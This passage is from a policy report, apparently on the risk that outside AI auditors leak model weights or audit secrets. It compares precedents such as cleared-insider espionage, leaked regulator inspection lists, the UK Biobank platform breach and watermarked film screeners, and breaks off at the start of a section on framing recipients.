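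Grimes's lowest estimate of how often insiders leak was about four per million people a year, ten times this rate. At his rate, American clearance holders would have produced about 370 leakers in those 26 years. Perhaps nine out of ten escaped public notice, but Grimes's rate is also likely too high, since he studied only secrets that came out. At the PERSEREC rate, a group of 100 people would have a 0.004% chance of producing a detected offender in a year. That figure describes average clearance holders, many of whom know nothing a foreign government would pay for, so it is far too optimistic for people with access to an unusually valuable secret.

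### Why they did it, and when they decided

Money was the main motive for 63% of the offenders who began in the 1980s, but for only 37% of those who began later. Of the later group, 35% put another country or cause ahead of the United States, and 15% acted mainly out of resentment, usually about work. Herbig found payment records for 50 of the later group, and 34 of them received nothing. A credit check can reveal debts but not sympathy for a foreign leader such as Fidel Castro.

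Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy. Most spies decide later, when their circumstances change. Offenders' ages give a rough idea of the delay. Half of the offenders since 1990 were 40 or older when they began, and none was under 20. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer who worked for a contractor in Hawaii, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese student and began telling her about war plans and missile defences. He was required to report foreign contacts, and he reported her under a man's name.

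In the earlier group of 150 spies, 41 had been through a divorce, a death in the family or some other upheaval in the months before they started spying. Such events may not do much to distinguish spies from other people, because plenty of people who never spy go through them too.

The rare exceptions did great damage. A Cuban intelligence officer recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. Myers became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years. Montes practised for lie-detector tests while training in Cuba in 1985. Vetting works worst against people like these, who have prepared for the investigators' questions.

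### What vetting missed in four famous leaks

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010. Her supervisors had seen signs of serious distress, including violent outbursts, but she kept her access. From her work computer, she could search diplomatic cables from all over the world and copy them onto blank CDs.

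Supervisors had ignored an even clearer warning in Berlin in 1983. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant, told them that he no longer wanted his job and that they should take away his clearance. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, his supervisors sent him to counselling instead because he would have been hard to replace. Carney went on to spy for East Germany for six years. Colleagues twice walked in while he was photographing documents, apologized for disturbing him and left.

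Edward Snowden, who exposed the PRISM surveillance program in 2013, was a contractor at the National Security Agency. By his own account, he came to object to the surveillance while working in intelligence, years after his first clearance. He had been a systems administrator and could reach files unrelated to his work. The agency later required two people to take part in some of the administrators' work.

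An employee stole the CIA's hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing them the next year under the name Vault 7. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. The CIA's internal review, *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), found that the employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes from a network where nobody monitored what users did. Staff shared administrators' passwords, and nothing effectively stopped them from copying files to portable drives. Managers had also failed to act together on warning signs about people with access. The agency noticed the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it a year later, and the task force wrote that "we might still be unaware of the loss" if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet.

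The CIA task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder that held the finished versions of the tools. That folder was better protected than the files that leaked. The thief had the same clearance for both but apparently took only the poorly protected files. This is unusually direct evidence that technical controls matter, although the folder's size may also have helped, because several terabytes are harder to copy.

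Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine in a Discord chat group in 2022 and 2023. He had received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 even though, prosecutors later said, his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails. By late 2021, the Defense Department had about 3.6 million people in continuous vetting, presumably including him. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had failed to act properly after at least four security incidents, according to CBS News. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people. Teixeira's colleagues didn't know he was posting documents online, but they knew enough to cut off his access.

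People with Top Secret clearances still leak. In June 2025, a judge sentenced Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, to 37 months in prison for leaking documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. A month earlier, prosecutors had charged Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, with trying to pass secrets to a friendly foreign government. He worked in the division that looks for insider threats. He allegedly copied the information onto a notepad by hand, which a ban on portable drives would not prevent. In January 2026, prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a contractor, with illegally keeping classified documents.

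### Compartments at the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, relied heavily on compartments that limited each person to the part of the secret they needed. Most of its more than 100,000 workers didn't know what they were making. But at Los Alamos, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall needed to understand the bomb to design it, and both described it to the Soviet Union. David Greenglass, a machinist there, passed on sketches of parts.

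Vetting also failed. Fuchs had been a Communist in Germany, but American officials accepted Britain's assurance that he was safe without investigating him themselves. He confessed in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and Hall never faced trial. The compartments kept the design from thousands of factory workers who might have leaked it, but couldn't stop leaks by the few people whose work required knowing all of it.

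### Is there evidence that vetting works?

Agencies reject some of the people they vet. In 2014 the National Security Agency denied 9.2% of clearances, the CIA 6.5% and the FBI 0.1%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). Officials warned that agencies may count denials differently, so the FBI's low rate doesn't necessarily mean it was more lenient. The public version of ODNI's 2019 report leaves out the intelligence agencies' denial rates.

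We can't tell from a denial rate how many leaks vetting prevented, because we don't know how often the rejected applicants would have leaked. To measure that, an agency would have to give secrets to people who had failed the checks. Suppose an agency turns away 5% of applicants and fills their places with people who pass. If the rejected applicants would have leaked no more often than the others, vetting prevents no leaks. If they would have leaked ten times as often, it cuts leaks by about 31%, and if a hundred times as often, by about 83%.

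Comparing cleared people with everyone else doesn't show whether vetting reduces leaks either. Between 1990 and 2015, there were 29 offenders without a clearance, out of roughly 215 million American adults in an average year, so cleared people offended about 80 times as often. This reflects opportunity, since most people have no secrets to sell. Many offenders without a clearance depended on someone who had one. Of the 62 in Herbig's full list, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access. A clearance check on an employee may reveal little about what a spouse would do with documents the employee brings home.

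Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of the 150 spies in their study had shown at least one behaviour or condition that the guidelines list as a concern, with debts and foreign ties among the most common. But spies are so rare that these signs are of little use for predicting who will become one. If a fifth of four million clearance holders have also shown at least one, about one of those 800,000 people a year would become a detected offender. An agency can reasonably turn down an applicant with large gambling debts, because wrongly rejecting someone does it little harm, but it can't treat everyone in debt as a suspect.

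Routine checks have missed active spies. At least six people in the study received or kept clearances while they were already spying, including James Hall, an Army warrant officer who passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to East Germany and the Soviet Union. But vetting can stop a spy from collecting more secrets even if it doesn't identify him as a spy. David Boone, an Army codebreaker who was also one of the six, offered his services to the Soviet embassy in 1988. Two years later, investigators noticed his debts and took away his access, although nobody suspected him of spying until 1998.

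Vetting can also backfire. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer who worked on stealth aircraft, feared that his next reinvestigation would uncover his debts and that he would lose his job, so he tried to sell documents to the Soviets. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard after he failed a lie-detector test, and he took revenge by telling Moscow what he remembered. Hackers also target vetting files. In breaches discovered in 2015, they obtained files on more than 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Such files would be useful to anyone recruiting spies because they show who has debts or foreign relatives.

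When the Air Force withdrew Brian Orr's access to a satellite control network in 2011, he retired and took sensitive technical data with him. He later sold it to an undercover FBI agent for $5,000. An owner that stops trusting someone therefore has to secure the material before that person can react, which is much easier with hosted access than with copy access.

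## Have auditors and inspectors leaked what they were shown?

Auditors and inspectors examine other organizations' secrets for a living, which makes them the closest precedent for AI auditors. Some have leaked what they were shown. In the best-documented cases, they usually did it to help an employer or their own careers, and less often because they thought the public ought to know.

### KPMG and the secret inspection lists

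In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks accounting firms by inspecting some of their audits of companies. It keeps secret which audits it will inspect until it notifies the firm, so that nobody can tidy up the files first. In 2014 it reported faults in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% the year before.

KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the team that inspected it. In a settlement with the US securities regulator, the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), KPMG admitted that Sweet moved confidential files to a personal hard drive on his last day at the PCAOB. The files included the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Sweet testified that a senior KPMG partner, David Middendorf, told him to be fully open with such information and to remember who paid him.

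Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder sent him more material from the PCAOB while he was pushing KPMG to hire her. After she joined, another friend at the PCAOB, Jeffrey Wada, phoned her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients. Wada was angry about missing a promotion, and the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges he was looking for a job at KPMG when he leaked. KPMG had already signed off the audits, but its policy kept the files open for another 45 days, so staff went back over the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes.

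The leak improved KPMG's inspection results. In its 2016 inspections, the PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG had checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, a long-standing weakness. After the leak came out, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found faults in that area in six. An AI developer that learned an auditor's secret test questions could prepare its model for them in the same way.

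Sweet also leaked information about one inspected firm to its competitor, which is the kind of leak AI developers worry about. He sent a KPMG partner the PCAOB's criticisms of another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win a different bank's business.

The scheme ended in 2017, when a KPMG partner who had been warned about an inspection became suspicious and the firm reported it. KPMG paid $50 million, which also settled charges that its auditors had cheated on training exams. A judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free while they appealed. In 2023, prosecutors conceded in a Second Circuit *Motion Information Statement* that the convictions could not stand, because the fraud law they had used covers only property and the lists had value only for regulation. The court also threw out the guilty pleas, according to Bloomberg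 Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024), although Holder had served eight months by then. A developer's weights are commercial property, so prosecutors should have less trouble convicting someone who steals them.

KPMG now locks its files within two business days. The PCAOB announced that it had reinforced its safeguards, but a review for the SEC four years after the leak found large gaps (Kalorama Legal Services, *Report on the Corporate Governance of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, 2021). The PCAOB had no system to stop people with access to its document stores from emailing files out, nobody monitored the access logs in real time, and no explicit policy prohibited staff from forwarding secrets to their personal email.

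### Goldman Sachs and the New York Fed

Rohit Bansal examined banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until March 2014. Goldman Sachs hired him that July and put him on a team advising a bank he had recently examined. According to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*, Goldman had received a notice that barred him from working on that bank's affairs until early 2015. His friend Jason Gross, who still worked at the New York Fed, sent about 35 confidential documents to Bansal's personal email on about 20 occasions. Bansal forwarded them to his Goldman account and circulated some of them.

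The Federal Reserve Board's *In the Matter of The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* found that Goldman staff had used regulators' confidential information, including some about other institutions, in presentations to attract clients. Goldman had not monitored its email for such documents, but it dismissed Bansal and his supervisor and reported the matter to the authorities.

Goldman paid $50 million to New York's state regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft, and the Federal Reserve Board (2015) barred Bansal from banking for life. In 2022 it also barred Joseph Jiampietro, a Goldman managing director who had been an adviser to another bank regulator. The Federal Reserve had alleged that he obtained and used such secrets starting in 2012, and that his managers had told him to bring in more revenue.

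US law already made senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank whose examination they had led. After the Goldman case, the Federal Reserve extended this rule from 100 people to about 250, Funds Society reported. RegAlert's *SR 21-13* summarizes a later rule under which someone independent must review an examiner's work if, within a year of leaving, the examiner joins a bank they supervised.

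A waiting period wouldn't have stopped Gross or Wada, because neither had changed jobs. Sweet and Bansal each moved to a firm that valued what they knew, and when that knowledge went out of date, friends at their former workplaces gave them more. An AI developer can cancel a departing auditor's login the same day, but colleagues who stay behind could still pass on information because they keep their access.

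### PwC Australia and the tax plans

Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting firm PwC, advised Australia's Treasury on new laws to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. He signed a confidentiality agreement in December 2013. He nevertheless passed the plans to colleagues in Australia and abroad, who marketed ways around the main law to clients (Australian Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee, *PwC*, 2023). PwC earned at least A$2.5 million from the first round of this work, which put A$180 million a year in tax at risk.

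PwC later gave the Senate the names of 63 partners and staff who had received at least one email with the confidential information. The firm argued that many had done nothing wrong, because the email went to two large distribution groups and nothing in it showed a breach of confidence. That may well be true, but the case also shows how easily information given to one approved recipient can reach dozens of people.

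The law took effect in January 2016, and by April the tax office had noticed companies working to avoid it. PwC delayed the inquiry by claiming legal privilege over thousands of documents, and the tax office did not find the first hints of a leak until the end of 2017. Secrecy rules then prevented it from telling the Treasury the details. In February 2018 the Treasury had Collins sign his third confidentiality agreement.

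The public learned of the leak in January 2023, when the Tax Practitioners Board (2023) announced it had banned Collins from working as a tax agent for two years. PwC had to report to the board twice a year on how it managed conflicts of interest. That July it let go eight partners, including its former chief executive, according to InDaily Queensland's *The world ‘deserves the truth’ behind PwC scandal* (2024). The board closed its last cases in October 2025. A 2024 law lets tax officials warn the Treasury about suspected breaches like this one and raised the maximum penalty for promoting tax avoidance schemes from A$7.8 million to A$780 million.

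In all three cases, someone other than the owner of the secret detected the leak. KPMG and Goldman reported their own employees, and the Australian tax office noticed what PwC's clients were doing. An AI developer is unlikely to get such help from a competitor or a foreign intelligence service that has its weights.

### LuxLeaks and leaks of conscience

Antoine Deltour worked as an auditor for PwC in Luxembourg, where the firm obtained tax rulings for its clients. In these letters, the tax authority agreed in advance how it would tax a company, often very lightly. Just before he left in October 2010, Deltour was copying training materials when he found a folder of rulings. He copied it too, about 45,000 pages in total, and later gave the rulings to a French journalist, Édouard Perrin. After Perrin's television report in 2012, another PwC employee, Raphaël Halet, gave Perrin 16 more documents.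 An international group of journalists published the rulings in 2014 under the name LuxLeaks.

Neither man leaked the documents for money. A Luxembourg court gave both men suspended prison sentences and fines in 2016, but higher courts later accepted that Deltour was a whistleblower and cleared him of most charges. An appeal court reduced Halet's sentence to a €1,000 fine. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that even this fine had violated his freedom of expression, because the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to PwC. EU countries have automatically exchanged information about cross-border tax rulings since 2017, and a 2019 EU directive protects whistleblowers.

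Inspectors have also broken confidentiality over what they saw as wrongdoing. Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, claimed in a 2013 lawsuit that she had lost her job for refusing to change her findings about Goldman. She attached internal emails and Goldman documents to her complaint, and the New York Fed argued that these were confidential and that the public had no right to see them. A judge dismissed the case, according to the law firm SSEK Partners Group. Journalists later broadcast recordings she had secretly made at work.

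An AI auditor with the same motive would want to publish test results or internal emails, since releasing the weights would give a dangerous model to everyone. The exception is an auditor who thinks no company should control such a model. For the others, a regulator that takes complaints seriously could make a public leak unnecessary. PwC could also have prevented Deltour's leak by restricting the folder to auditors who needed it.

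### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, so its inspectors have to see facilities that governments and companies want to keep secret. Its standard agreement obliges it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to share what it learns only with staff who need it. A country can reject an individual inspector. It can also require inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises without taking copies, an arrangement similar to hosted access to a model.

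These rules haven't prevented disputes. In June 2010 Iran barred two inspectors, accusing them of false reporting and of revealing information too early. The IAEA defended them, and outsiders can't tell who was right. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran do leak, often within hours, but by then dozens of governments have them, so the inspectors aren't the obvious source. An AI audit report could spread the same way, which is a reason to keep the most dangerous details out of it.

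A more serious breach involved a separate United Nations commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s and borrowed many of its inspectors from governments. In January 1999, American officials told reporters that US spies had worked undercover on its teams. Background checks by the lending government would not have prevented this, because that government wanted the secrets. The commission's successor hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them.

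### How often does this happen?

Three PCAOB officials leaked in the KPMG case. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, noted that the PCAOB's 2024 budget called for 946 employees. If the PCAOB had been that large from 2003 to 2017, its staff would have worked about 13,000 employee-years, and three leakers would be a rate of about 0.02% per employee per year. The true rate was higher, because the PCAOB started small and many employees never saw an inspection list. The rate also understates the damage. Going Concern's *PCAOB Releases Teaser Trailer of 2018 Inspection Findings* reports 700 audits reviewed for 2018. If the PCAOB reviewed as many in 2017, Wada's list of 47 audits that year covered about 7% of them.

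The best available denominator for a Federal Reserve leak rate is the roughly 100 senior examiners subject to the old waiting rule. Bansal had held one of the jobs it covered. One offender among 100 examiners over ten years would be a rate of 0.1% a year.

At these rates, ten auditors with access for a year would have a 0.2% to 1% chance of a leak that becomes known. Both figures are rough because they come from institutions chosen for having leaked, and they leave out any leaks that stayed hidden. The three PCAOB officials also didn't act independently, since Sweet helped Holder get her job and Holder received Wada's lists.

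### Would AI auditors be more careful?

Independent AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research mostly depend on developers for access, so a single leak could put them out of business. But KPMG, Goldman and PwC were large enough to survive their scandals.

But leaks come from individuals, whose interests can differ from their employer's. Holder and Wada damaged the PCAOB's reputation while looking out for their own careers. AI evaluation is a small field, and a skilled evaluator's obvious next employer is a developer, which can usually pay far more. People already move between the two. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Jade Leung left OpenAI for the British government's AI Security Institute. Moves in the other direction, from evaluators to developers, are more worrying for leaks, but there seems to be no public count of them. Evaluators also tend to work for several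 competing developers at once, so they could pass one client's secrets to another, as Sweet did with the Spanish bank.

A one-year waiting period might work better in AI than in banking, because secrets about models lose their value quickly. But it would make evaluation a less attractive career, since people who wanted to leave would have few other places to work. Paying evaluators during the wait would help, but small nonprofits may not be able to afford it.

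Job changes threaten know-how more than weights. Wada could read 13 names over the phone, but to take weights an auditor would have to copy files, as Sweet and Deltour did. Assessors who work on the developer's own machines may be unable to do that.

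## Do controlled environments stop research data from leaking?

Medical researchers have tried both copy access and hosted access on a large scale. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on half a million British volunteers, let approved researchers download the data for 12 years, then moved nearly all new work to a platform it controls. Data leaked either way. Researchers carelessly posted downloaded files online, and in 2026 people in China offered to sell data that Biobank believes they had exported from the platform. But the platform lacked a standard safeguard, a check on the files that researchers took out.

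### How a controlled environment works

A controlled environment is a room or computer system where people can work on restricted material but cannot take it out. Health researchers usually call it a trusted research environment. Statistics offices have long run such rooms for researchers who need records of individual people or businesses.

The data owner checks the identity of anyone who comes in or logs on. Researchers analyze the data on the owner's computers, which block copying and log what each person does. When researchers want to take out a result, such as a chart or a table of averages, a checker looks for anything that could reveal an individual's record and releases the file only if it seems safe. This step is called output checking, or an airlock. In a tender notice, UK Biobank (2026) said that analysts or administrators had so far done this work by hand.

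Output checking is hard because two tables that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Suppose one table gives the average income of ten villagers as £30,000, and another gives the average for everyone except the doctor as £25,000. The ten earn £300,000 in total and the other nine earn £225,000, so the doctor earns £75,000. A checker who sees the tables a month apart could easily miss this. AI models create another problem, because a file of trained weights may look like a research result but still contain the data. The committee that investigated the 2026 leak for UK Biobank (2026) saw a reasonable prospect that a model trained on participants' records could later reproduce them.

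A checker's mistakes matter less for bulk theft than for small accidental leaks. If a checker misses one bad file in ten, an honest researcher who overlooks one revealing table has a 10% chance of leaking it. A thief who splits a stolen table into 20 files has almost no chance of getting them all out unnoticed, though disguising the data well would improve those odds.

Many data owners plan their controls with a checklist called the Five Safes. Britain's Office for National Statistics published an early version, with only four safes, in 2003. Biobank says it followed the checklist even when it was sending out copies of its data.

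| Part of the Five Safes | Biobank's downloads, 2012–2024 | Biobank's platform, August 2024 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Health research in the public interest | Same |
| Safe people | Background checks on institutions and researchers | Same, plus compulsory training |
| Safe data | No names, addresses or health service numbers | Same |
| Safe settings | A contract to keep the data secure | Biobank's own system, with its original files blocked from download |
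| Safe outputs | Biobank reviewed publications | Same, with no check on files before they left |

Biobank counted a contract as a safe setting and a review of published papers as a check on outputs. Neither physically stops a researcher from sharing data. In March 2026, the month before the sale came to light, the campaign group medConfidential pointed out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed whether it met the Five Safes.

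### Twelve years of downloads

Under the contract, an institution promised to keep the data secure, not to share it, and to delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data.

Many of the known leaks were accidents. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded participants' data to GitHub along with the code. Biobank warned researchers about this in *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* (2022). The Guardian later reported that Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, and that one exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for over 400,000 participants.

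Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation. But as Rocher and Morley (2026) argue in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a record is often unique even without a name, so someone who already knows a few facts about a participant might be able to identify them.

If each of the 4,000 projects ran for three years, 80 notices is about 0.7% per project per year. This is only a rough guide to the leak rate, because one careless upload could lead to several notices and Biobank can't have found every exposed file.

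Biobank has also struggled to get the copies back. By June 2026, about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended still hadn't confirmed that they deleted the data. The contract lets Biobank audit them, but an audit can't easily rule out a forgotten copy on someone's laptop.

### The platform's missing check

Biobank opened its platform to all researchers in 2021 because the participants' complete genome sequences were too large to send out. It never allowed anyone to download those sequences, and in August 2024 it extended the ban to the rest of its data. Projects already under way could keep the copies they had. About 200 institutions have exemptions, which Biobank introduced after medical imaging researchers complained that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

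That October, UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* (2024) told volunteers that researchers "will no longer download" their data. But the block on downloads covered only the files Biobank had supplied. Researchers could still download their own results, and the software couldn't distinguish a result from an altered copy of the original data. Someone willing to break the rules could alter a file and download it as if it were a result.

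Biobank knew about this gap and started work on a specification for automated checks in March 2025. NHS England, which runs England's health service, would not let family doctors' records onto the platform without those checks. Biobank began looking for a supplier in February 2026, two months before the leak came to light, and kept the platform open in the meantime.

### The copies on sale in 2026

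On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba where individuals sell to each other. Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned Biobank or similar projects. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

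| What the seller advertised | Where Biobank traced the data | Explanation as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records of all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login |
| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of data | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital for the screenshot, Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital for a dataset from the seller | None |
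| Data that turned out to include some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee outside the project used a registered researcher's account |

Biobank believes that all three datasets were modified and then exported from the platform. That would date the exports to after August 2024, because until then people could download most of the data unmodified. But Biobank relied on the hospitals' accounts and could not verify them. The Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data in earlier years, so an old copy could be the source. The platform's supplier has provided logs going back to mid-2024 that might show where the data came from, but Biobank warns that they may be incomplete.

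If the hospitals are right, at least two of the sellers were people Biobank had never approved, who got in with someone else's login, as most of the Mythos Preview group reportedly did. Stricter vetting of the registered researchers might have helped only if it identified those who would share an account or fail to protect it. The platform's supplier has introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password, such as a code sent to a phone. That stops a thief who has only the password, but a colleague who shares a password can share the code too. A guard who checks faces at the door of a secure room would be harder to get around.

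The logs didn't prevent the leak either. The supplier looked for unusual downloads and alerted Biobank to them, but only afterwards. Biobank searched the internet for exposed data but missed the listings. The independent expert who reviewed the case thought Biobank might never have learned of the sale without the email. In April, UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* promised daily monitoring of all exported files.

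Alibaba removed the listings, and Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But a firm working for Biobank obtained participants' records linked to one listing, and the Beijing hospital apparently got a dataset from another seller. The sellers could evidently supply the data, so other people may have copies that Biobank doesn't know about.

### Did the platform reduce leaks?

If an average of 3,000 projects were using the platform, which is a guess, three leaks in the 20 months after August 2024 would be a rate of about 0.06% per project per year, a tenth of the rate for downloads. But private sales are much harder for Biobank to find than files exposed on GitHub, which it can search. If Biobank learned of only one platform leak in ten, the two rates would be about the same.

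The platform is most likely to prevent accidental leaks, because researchers who have no data on their own computers can't upload it to GitHub by mistake. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called preventing downloads of participants' data the most important change, because the old system relied on trust. But Biobank also trained tens of thousands of researchers in the second half of 2024, and it threatens permanent bans in its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*. Its report on the leak doesn't break down exposed files by year, so we can't tell whether accidents became less common after 2024, let alone whether the platform was responsible.

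The evidence on deliberate theft is weaker. The data Biobank believes people exported were tables, not genome sequences, which is what we would expect if the block on sequences worked. But the sequences take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), so few people could have stored them all anyway. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), a letter in Nature, argues that hosting data reduces breaches but cannot fully prevent misuse by approved users, and calls for real-time audits of data use, backed by legal penalties. Inoue (2026) likewise argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that logs and other technical safeguards need institutions that are accountable for what happens to the data. Biobank has banned four of the hospitals it investigated, which gives others a reason to stop their staff from sharing logins.

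The platform did make it much easier to cut off access. On 23 April 2026, Biobank closed it to everyone at the government's request. But Biobank couldn't cut off access to the downloaded copies that roughly 1,200 projects still held. The last of those projects are due to end in April 2027.

### What the controls cost researchers

Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers about the closure, which stopped their analyses mid-run. It expected to reopen in early May. Collins (2026), Biobank's chief executive, later announced a gradual reopening from September in *UKB-RAP*, but researchers were still asking for news in mid-September. A University of Manchester notice, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), invites users to a meeting on 16 December about a "staged reopening".

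Under Collins's plan, researchers can't take out any results at first. Biobank will then introduce manual checks with limited capacity, followed by automated checks by early 2027. In April, it had hoped to have the automated checks around the end of 2026. *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that outside experts must first confirm that the platform is secure, and Biobank will restrict uploads from untrusted sources. Biobank said in *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) that it expected the next release in the first half of 2027.

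Researchers complained about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and milestones for funded projects. Only 97 of about 1,280 requests to Biobank's help desk up to 7 May were about the leak or the closure, but this may understate the harm, because Biobank had told researchers they would be back at work within weeks. Collins has since extended every project by six months, which eases Biobank's own time limits but doesn't extend university thesis deadlines or grants.

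Much of this disruption came from adding the check after thousands of projects already depended on the platform. The running costs are a better guide for a new program. Biobank estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 360 researchers, so it wants to automate the checks. An AI developer with a few dozen auditors could probably check every file by hand.

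## Does marking each copy deter or identify leakers?

An owner that has to hand out copies can make each one slightly different, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. Film studios have done this for more than 20 years with screeners, the copies of films they send to award voters. The marks have identified leakers, but it is hard to show that they reduced leaks. They would help even less against someone who stole a model's weights and used them in secret.

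### Carmine Caridi's tapes

In January 2004 the FBI arrested Russell Sprague, an Illinois man, for spreading films online, some of which had not yet reached cinemas. Investigators traced the films to the actor Carmine Caridi through a digital watermark, a hidden code in each tape, according to the FBI's *Homewood Man Arrested for Illegal Duplication and Distribution of Motion Pictures* (2004). Caridi had been a member of the Academy for 22 years, and studios sent him copies of films so that he could vote on the Oscars. He admitted passing them to Sprague, who pleaded guilty to copyright infringement. The Academy expelled Caridi.

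The watermark showed whose tapes had leaked, but not who had copied them. For that, investigators needed other evidence, such as Caridi's admission.

### Did the marks reduce film leaks?

The blogger Andy Baio has tracked pirated copies of Oscar-nominated films since 2003. The table lists his counts as other sites reported them. He made some counts on the day of the nominations and others closer to the ceremony, so small differences between them mean little.

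| Oscar year | Nominated films that leaked as screeners | Nominated films that leaked in high quality from any source |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 81% | – |
| 2009 | – | 88% |
| 2010 | 41% | – |
| 2011 | 38% | 66% |
| 2021 | 9% | 100% |
| 2022 | Three films | 88%, with weeks to go |

The first figure comes from Centives' *Pirates Watch Oscar Nominated Movies At A Higher Quality* (2015). The 2021 and 2022 figures come from TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*, which puts the early peak at 100%.

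Caridi's expulsion did not stop the leaks. Five years later, 23 of 26 nominated films were online in DVD quality on nomination day, according to *Pirating the 2009 Oscars*, a kottke.org blog post. That total includes copies of retail DVDs, but *2009 Oscar Piracy Stats* (Geist, 2009) reported that almost all the copies came from screeners.

Leaks then became less common. SlashFilm's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before* reported that in 2010 only 14 of 34 nominated films leaked, although Academy members had received screeners of 30. The typical leak also came later, 21 days after a film's release instead of 11. *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* reported a further small drop. By 2012, in a post quoted by Silicon Florist (2012), Baio wrote that the MPAA, Hollywood's trade association, "seems to be winning".

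These percentages can understate how much recipients' behavior changed, because one leaker is enough to put a film online. If 6,000 people receive a film and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the film is almost certain to leak. If marks deterred nine out of ten of those leakers, it would still have a 45% chance of leaking. So the high figure for 2009 doesn't prove that marks deterred nobody, and the fall in 2010 may reflect a large drop in how likely each recipient was to leak. But studios had been using watermarks for at least six years by then, so the marks alone don't explain why leaks fell when they did.

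Pirates also found better copies elsewhere. Candler Blog's *Pirating the 2015 Oscars* (2015) reports that 44% of the nominees in 2015 leaked in high quality from a source other than screeners or retail releases, the highest share Baio had recorded. Most screeners were still DVDs, while pirates wanted high definition. Baio suspected that the new sources could be anywhere "from mastering studios to the mailroom" (quoted in Six Colors' *Pirating the 2015 Oscars*) and thought they might be harder to find than leaks by voters. Screener leaks could therefore fall without voters becoming more careful, because a pirate with a better copy doesn't need a voter's DVD.

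The move to streaming makes the later figures just as hard to interpret. The Academy now offers voters a streaming platform, which gained watermarks in 2020, according to Akamai (2020), one of its suppliers. Screener leaks then fell to their lowest level. But more than half of the films nominated in 2022 had premiered on a streaming service, where pirates can usually copy a film the day it comes out. TorrentFreak thinks this contributed more to the fall than the industry's efforts against piracy. *The Power of the Dog*, that year's most nominated film, leaked as a screener more than two months before its release, but the leaker's information suggested that the copy came from a film festival rather than an award voter.

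Many cases also went unsolved despite the marks, at least publicly. The BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy* linked the vast majority of illegal copies of that year's nominees to a group called Hive-CM8, but very little was known about the group.

Deterrence could help an auditor program more than it helped the studios. With ten recipients who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking, deterring nine out of ten leakers would cut the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.1%. Auditors could also lose their careers if they were identified as leakers. But for the mark to deter them, they would have to know about it, and it would have to survive an attempt to remove it.

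### How two recipients can frame a third

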